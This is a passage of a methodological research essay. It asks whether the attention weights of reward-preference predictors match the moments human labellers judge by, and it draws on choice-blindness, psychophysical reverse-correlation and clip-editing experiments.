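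As with gaze, agreement between people gives a ceiling. If five people mark each clip, a researcher can average the overlap between every pair of people. If that average is 0.5 and the weights overlap with people's marks by 0.45, the weights do nearly as well as another labeller would. This comparison should include only labellers who chose the same clip, since anyone who preferred the flipped robot presumably had different reasons. Even careful labellers may agree little, because people can reject the same clip for different reasons, and then no single curve of weights could match them all.

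Unlike the importance weights, the marks can also depend on the other clip in the pair. Showing some clips in two different pairs would reveal how often they do.

If people mark each moment as good or bad, as Holk's highlights allow, researchers can also test the direction of its effect. The predictor's reward should be above the clip's score $S$ at the good moments and below it at the bad ones, which may not hold even if the weights peak at every marked moment.

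### How well people know their own reasons

Even a perfect score would mean little if people don't know what decided their choices. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) summarises some of the psychological evidence that they often don't. In an experiment that Nisbett and Wilson reported in 1977, people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned its position, and people explained their choices by nonexistent differences between the stockings.

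In choice-blindness experiments, researchers ask people to explain choices they never made. In 2005, Johansson, Hall and colleagues had people choose between two faces, then secretly swapped the chosen face for the other. People noticed 13% of the swaps at the time, and many gave detailed, confident reasons for preferring the face they had rejected. In later experiments on moral and political attitudes, participants noticed between a third and a half of the swaps.

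Wu ran a version with the kind of labelling used to train language models. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of AI responses. After some choices, they saw only the response they had selected, on a new page, and had to justify their choice. Four times per person, they saw the rejected response instead, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one." Participants objected to only 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 never objected. One participant had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. When shown the other response, which says that Lucifer is a planet, they praised its "specific and accurate information".

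The 9% may understate how much people noticed. A justification counted as a detection only if it explicitly said the response was the wrong one, so criticising the displayed text wasn't enough. Nine participants who had never objected described the swapping in a questionnaire afterwards. Some of the other justifications fitted the original choice better than the displayed text, so those participants may have remembered their reasons without noticing the swap.

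The swaps show that a fluent, specific justification is weak evidence that a person remembers their reasons, because people also produce such justifications for choices they didn't make. The swaps don't show that people's explanations of their real choices are false. People may look for a response's merits because they have just read that they chose it.

This matters for PREDILECT, whose explanation page had much the same layout, showing only the chosen video beside a request for reasons. A participant could have rewatched the video and described whatever looked good the second time. Researchers could test for this by sometimes replaying the rejected video instead. To test marks, they could tell people that a clip they had rejected was the one they had chosen, then ask them to highlight its good moments. If the marks fell in the same places as those of people who really had chosen the clip,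 they would reflect the clip's content more than how anyone decided.

### When reports are more reliable

Defenders of self-report can reply that people explain their choices more accurately when the cause is easy to notice and the question comes immediately. Few people would think of shelf position as a reason to like a pair of stockings, but a robot landing on its back is hard to miss, and Kim and colleagues' instructions told labellers to mark it down. Many of Wu's pairs, by contrast, were probably close calls. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, when guessing would give about 50%, so they may have had few clear reasons to remember.

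The part of this reply about noticeable causes is stronger than the part about asking quickly, since choice blindness still occurred in Wu's study when the justification page appeared 0.8 seconds after the choice. But an obvious cause also makes the report less informative. A labeller who has read the maze instructions might mark the flip because they remember deciding by it or because they assume they did, and the marks would look identical. Marks would be more informative in pairs with no conspicuous event, but people are also more likely to be wrong about their reasons in those pairs.

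If the importance weights matched people's highlights well, and better than the baselines did, that would show that the predictor puts its weight where people say their reasons were. This would be stronger evidence than Kim and colleagues', since the labellers would have marked the moments without seeing the curves. But the labellers and the network might both favour conspicuous movements, so a match would not show that the marked moments decided the labels.

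A poor match wouldn't prove the weights wrong either. Suppose labellers tend to prefer whichever robot is still moving when the clip ends, but don't realise it. Their preference labels would reflect this habit, so a predictor could learn it and give the last steps a high weight, but the labellers wouldn't know to highlight those steps. The weights would then be a better guide to the labellers' judgement than their own highlights.

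Asking for reasons may also change later judgements. Wu cites a study in which people shown swapped faces carried the altered preference into later choices. Labellers who have to justify every choice could show a milder effect and begin to favour clips whose merits are easy to describe. To check for this, a second group could label the same pairs without giving reasons. Or the labellers could finish all their choices before marking anything, though they would then have more time to forget.

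### Training on the marks

Like any training target, highlights lose much of their value as a test once a model has learned from them. Karalus's method trains the model on them. For each step, it measures how strongly the predicted reward responds to small changes in the state and action, averaged over several noisy copies of the clip. Steps with a strong response count as the model's explanation. One extra term in the loss penalises explanations that differ from the labeller's marks, and another favours explanations with few important steps, on the assumption that people mark only a few.

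Testing on new clips and new labellers would rule out memorised marks, but the network might still have learned only how people explain their judgements. It could predict the marks equally well if they were all rationalisations. To find out whether preferences alone teach a network which moments people judged by, researchers should therefore score a network trained only on preferences, without using the marks to choose its settings.

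## Experiments on the people who judge

A viewer may watch a flip closely and later mark it as the reason for their choice, even though it did not decide that choice. To find out whether it did, researchers have to change what people see, or what they are told to judge by, and record whether their choices change.

### A human weight for each moment

Psychophysics, the study of how perception depends on physical stimuli, has a standard method for finding which moments people judge by. Researchers divide a clip into short bins. On every trial, a computer randomly makes each bin slightly better or worse, independently of the others, and a person then chooses between this clip and another. If a bin matters, the computer will have improved it more often in trials where the person chose the clip than in trials where they rejected it. Because the changes are random, a difference that persists over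 many trials means that they influenced the choice.

Logistic regression turns these differences into weights. If $x_k$ is the change made to bin $k$ of the left clip, then

$$P(\text{left}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\left(b+\sum_k \beta_k x_k\right)}}$$

where $b$ is the viewer's leaning towards the left clip before any changes, and $\beta_k$ is the human weight of bin $k$. The regression finds the values that best fit the choices. Unlike attention weights, human weights can be negative and don't have to sum to 1.

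Fischenich, Hots and colleagues (2019), in *Temporal weights in loudness*, used this method to find which parts of a one-second noise determine how loud it seems. A computer drew a random level for each of the noise's ten segments. After each noise, eight listeners said whether it was louder or softer than the others they had been hearing. They did this 1,000 times in each of five conditions, which differed in volume and background noise. The researchers fitted a separate regression for each listener in each condition.

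The beginning of the noise counted most in all five conditions. The weights roughly followed the curve

$$w(t)=c\left(D\,e^{-t/\tau}+1\right)$$

where $t$ is the time since the start, $c$ is the weight of the late parts, $D$ sets the extra weight at the start, and $\tau$ sets how slowly that extra weight fades. Average values from earlier experiments ($D=4.7$ and $\tau=280$ milliseconds) also fitted these listeners well. With those values, the first tenth of a second has 4.3 times the weight of the last.

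A moment's weight also depends on what happens in it. Fischenich, Hots and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal loudness weights*, made single segments 15 decibels louder or softer than the rest. In a continuous noise of ten segments, making the seventh louder multiplied its weight by about 39, partly because that segment normally counts for little. For the first segment, the increase was about ninefold. Listeners were told to judge the noise as a whole, but one loud segment could still dominate their answers.

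These results support part of the case for the Preference Transformer. People can weight moments very unevenly, and their weights can change with the content, as the network's do. The results don't show whether people judge robots in the same way. They also mean that the weights measured when people judge a steadily walking robot may not apply to a clip in which it flips.

A robot has many properties that an experiment could vary, whereas a noise has one obvious one. A simulator could tilt the robot's body by a few degrees in some bins, or slow it down, and the weights for tilt might peak at a different time from the weights for speed. Goupil, Ponsot and colleagues (2021), in *Listeners' perceptions of the certainty and honesty of a speaker*, faced the same problem with voices. Twenty French speakers each heard 880 pairs of made-up words whose pitch, loudness and speed a computer had varied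 at random over time, and chose the voice that better fitted a description such as "certain". The researchers compared the chosen and rejected voices at each point in time to get a separate curve for each property. A preference predictor has only one importance curve per clip, which could match the human curve for tilt but not the one for speed.

### How many choices the method needs

Suppose a three-second clip has ten bins of 0.3 seconds, and the computer raises or lowers each by one unit, so that $x_k$ is +1 or −1. If viewers choose the clip with probability $p$, each choice adds $p(1-p)$ to the statistical information about every weight. Near an even split, that is 0.25. After $N$ choices, the standard error of each weight is therefore about

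$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{0.25\,N}}=\frac{2}{\sqrt{N}}$$

which is 0.05 for 1,600 choices. A weight of 0.2 would then stand out clearly from zero. It means that improving the bin instead of worsening it raises the clip's chance of being chosen from 45% to 55%. Finding the peak is harder, because that requires comparing bins. The difference between two weights has a standard error of 0.07, so 1,600 choices could easily fail to separate a weight of 0.2 from one of 0.1.

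A pair needs more choices when most viewers prefer the same clip. If 90% choose it, $p(1-p)$ is only 0.09, and it takes about 4,400 choices to reach a standard error of 0.05. This is a problem for flips, because most people following Kim and colleagues' instructions would reject a flipped robot however well it walked in the other bins. The comparison clip should therefore be about equally unattractive.

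One labeller could make 1,600 choices in roughly two to three hours at Kim and colleagues' pace, and Fischenich and colleagues' listeners made 5,000 each. But an attention plot describes a single clip, so the matching human curve needs 1,600 choices about versions of that clip. Nobody could watch the same robot that often and still judge it afresh. The labeller could instead judge many clips with the flip always in the same bin, which would give their average weights around a flip.

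For individual clips, researchers need to pool choices from a group. If 160 people each judged ten versions of each of 20 pairs, they would make 200 choices each in less than half an hour, giving 1,600 choices per pair. The standard error of 0.05 assumes that everyone has the same weights. If a bin's true weight varied between people with a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error of the group average would rise only to about 0.052, but the average might not match any one person's weights. If half the group judged by the flip and half by the last second, the pooled curve would have two modest peaks, although no viewer had both. Ten choices per person for each pair are far too few to detect such a split.

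### Viewers who decide early

A human weight curve that falls over time has more than one explanation. *Psychophysical reverse correlation reflects both sensory and decision-making processes* (Okazawa, Sha and colleagues, 2018) simulated viewers who weighed every moment equally until the evidence reached a threshold for deciding, then ignored whatever came later. When the experimenter fixed the viewing time, the measured weights still fell steadily, because more and more viewers had already decided.

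Letting people answer as soon as they are ready creates a different distortion. Pressing a key takes a variable amount of time, so the last events before the key press come too late to affect the choice. This also lowers the measured weights. Okazawa and colleagues recommend fitting an explicit model of the decision process, and they mention that varying the stimulus length can make experiments with fixed viewing times more informative.

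If a viewer made up their mind after one second, nothing in the third second could have changed the verdict, so a low weight there is correct when the goal is to find decisive moments. But the low weight doesn't show that the viewer considers late events unimportant.

### Putting the model through the same experiment

A human weight measures how much a change to a clip affects a person's verdict. An attention weight does not measure the same effect on the predictor's verdict, because that effect also depends on the predictor's rewards. It would be fairer to show the predictor the same altered clips, record its choices, and run the same regression on them.

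Fischenich and colleagues tested an existing model of how loudness builds up over time. They recreated all 38,600 trials from the 2019 experiment, used the model to classify each noise as louder or softer, and calculated its weights. They tried six ways of summarising the model's output. Three gave nearly flat weights, and none gave the strong early peak found in people's weights. This was a harder test than it would be for a preference predictor, because nobody had trained the loudness model on these listeners' answers.

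Running the regression on a preference predictor as well as on people would test separately whether the model relies on the same moments as people and whether its attention shows which moments it relies on. Suppose the regression weights for both people and the predictor peak at the flip, but the attention weights peak when the robot comes to rest. The predictor would then be relying on the same moment as people, and only the attention plot would be misleading. If the attention weights matched the predictor's regression weights but not the human ones, the plot would accurately show which moments the predictor relies on, but not which moments people rely on.

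No published study appears to compare human weights of this kind with a preference predictor's attention. The loudness experiment is the closest precedent, but its model had no attention weights.

### Editing out an event

Slight changes to a bin can't remove a flip. To learn whether the flip decided the verdict, researchers have to show some people the original clip and others a version without the flip, each beside the same comparison clip. Using different people avoids the problem that someone who has seen the flip may remember it.

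Cutting the flipped steps is the simplest edit, but it shortens the clip and makes the robot jump from one position to another, which viewers may dislike in itself. Masking the steps with a grey screen keeps the timing, but anyone who sees the robot upright before the mask and on its back afterwards will know what happened. Masking is better suited to finding which visible details people need. *Temporal "Bubbles" reveal key features for point-light biological motion perception* (2008), for instance, adapted a masking technique called "bubbles" to study how people recognise human movement from a few moving dots.

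In a simulator, researchers can make a more natural edit by restoring the state just before the flip, changing the robot's next few actions so that it keeps its balance, and letting the simulation run on. The new clip obeys the same physics and has no visible join. The simulator also provides the clip's states and actions, so the predictor can judge the same edited clip that people do.

However, everything after the branch changes too. A robot that doesn't flip keeps walking and ends up closer to the goal, so viewers may prefer the new clip for the distance. Researchers can separate the two by making four versions, in which the robot flips or stays upright, and then either stops or goes on. To go on after a flip, it has to right itself first. Suppose these shares of viewers prefer each version to the same comparison clip:

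| | Robot then stops | Robot then goes on |
|---|---|---|
| Robot flips | 20% | 30% |
| Robot stays upright | 50% | 65% |

Removing the flip without changing what follows adds 30 or 35 percentage points, while replacing the standstill with continued movement adds 10 or 15. Comparing only the top-left and bottom-right versions, which differ in both respects, would show a gain of 45 points, and a researcher who attributed all of it to the flip would overstate the flip's effect. With 200 viewers per version, the difference between two of these shares has a standard error of at most 5 points. This design also directly tests whether people object to the flip or to the standstill, which a predictor trained on ordinary clips may confuse.

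Editing one event at a time can miss moments that matter only together, as with the robot that flips twice. People can't judge every combination of windows the way a predictor can, so researchers should choose in advance the combinations that seem likely to matter.

The method of small random changes can also detect joint effects if the regression includes a term such as $\gamma_{jk}x_jx_k$ for each pair of bins. The product $x_jx_k$ is again +1 or −1, so 1,600 choices also give $\gamma_{jk}$ a standard error of about 0.05. But ten bins make 45 pairs, and about two of them would appear significant at the 5% level by chance.

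Any edit may change verdicts for reasons unrelated to the event. As a control, researchers should branch the simulation at an uneventful moment, so that the robot takes slightly different steps with the same outcome. If this changes the verdicts as much as removing the flip does, the experiment hasn't shown that the flip matters. They can also ask other viewers to pick out the edited clips. If the edits look natural, these viewers should do no better than chance.

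Goupil and colleagues used edits to check their regression-style results. They found the pitch, loudness and speed patterns that made voices seem certain or honest, then applied those patterns to new recordings and tested them on other listeners. A study of robots could do the same by improving the bins with the highest human weights in one set of new clips and the bins with the lowest weights in another. If the human weights are right, the first set should gain more votes.

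People and models can also judge the same edited movements. Lange and Lappe (2008), in *The role of spatial and temporal information in biological motion perception*, altered the spatial and temporal structure of walking figures made of dots and compared people's performance on two tasks with a computational model's predictions. In the maze, researchers could remove the flip and compare how much the human vote and the predictor's probability change. If the vote changes a lot but the probability hardly changes, the predictor has not captured the flip's importance to people, even if it gives the flip a high weight.

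### Telling people what to judge by

Researchers can also keep the clips the same and try to change which moments people judge by. They could show the same pairs of clips to two randomly assigned groups of labellers, telling one group to judge by how the robot takes corners and the other by whether it falls. The weights in Kim and colleagues' plots peaked at these two events. The researchers would then train a separate predictor on each group's labels. If importance weights reveal what labellers judged by, they should be higher at corners in the first predictor and at falls in the second.

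The test depends on people following the instruction. The best evidence on whether they do comes from *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, by Stephane Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues. Participants compared short paths, most of them three moves long, that a delivery vehicle took on a grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 points, hitting a sheep lost 50, and each move used fuel. Once everyone had learned these rewards, the researchers tried to get them to judge the paths by either partial return (the points collected within the path) or regret (the points lost through poor choices).

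They tested whether each group's labels fitted the intended rule better than the labels of a control group.

| What the researchers changed | People per group | Fit to partial return | Fit to regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed each path's partial return or regret | 39 to 43 | Better (p < 0.01) | Better (p < 0.01) |
| Taught people to calculate and apply the rule | 10 | Better (p < 0.01) | Better (p < 0.01) |
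| Taught the rule, then switched to a different game | 10 | Better (p < 0.01) | No improvement |
| Changed only the question | 9 | Slightly better (p < 0.05) | No significant improvement |

Training people or showing them numbers can therefore change how they turn the same rewards into preferences. People who only saw the numbers were not explicitly told to use them. Changing the question had much less effect. The control group read "Which path do you prefer?", and the others read "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" In a later version of the game with random events, neither new question significantly shifted people towards its intended rule. One of them, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", significantly shifted people towards a rule it was not meant to encourage.

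The evidence is weaker than it looks from the p-values. In the three smaller experiments, the tests compared several hundred labels, but only nine or ten people per group supplied them, and one person's labels tend to resemble each other. The researchers also removed and replaced many people who misunderstood the game or weren't paying attention. In the training experiment, they removed nine of 19 people from both the control group and the partial-return group, but only one of 11 from the regret group. These uneven removals could have made the groups differ in ways that random assignment would otherwise prevent.

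Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues changed the rule people used to evaluate a path, but didn't measure which moments they judged by. People might still judge by the same moments under a new rule. Goupil and colleagues found something like this when they asked the same listeners about certainty in one session and honesty in another, a week apart. The pitch, loudness and speed curves for the two questions were strikingly similar.

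A study that tells people what to focus on therefore has to check that the instructions changed which moments decided their verdicts before examining the attention weights. Editing the clips can test this. Removing a fall should change many verdicts in the group judging by falls and few in the group judging by corners, and smoothing a clumsy turn should do the opposite. The instructions should include practice with feedback, since changing the wording alone may not be enough. Both groups should also get the same explanation of what their labels are for, because research cited by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues shows that people often change their answers when they think they are training a learning system.

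As in the test with two simulated labellers, many clips should contain only one of the two events. Researchers should train several networks on each group's labels and several more on random halves of the same group. If the average weight on fallen steps is 0.30 for one group and 0.15 for the other, but the halves of a single group differ by just as much, the instruction has had no detectable effect on the weights.

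If the weights change in line with the instructions people were given, this would be good evidence that the weights depend on what people judge by, but only for people who each follow one simple rule. Ordinary labellers may consider several things at once and weigh them differently from pair to pair.

If the weights don't change even though clip editing shows that the decisive moments have moved, the attention plots would look alike for two groups of people known to have judged by different events. The predictors may have learned the difference through their rewards instead. Comparing how the two networks respond to the edited clips would reveal whether they did.
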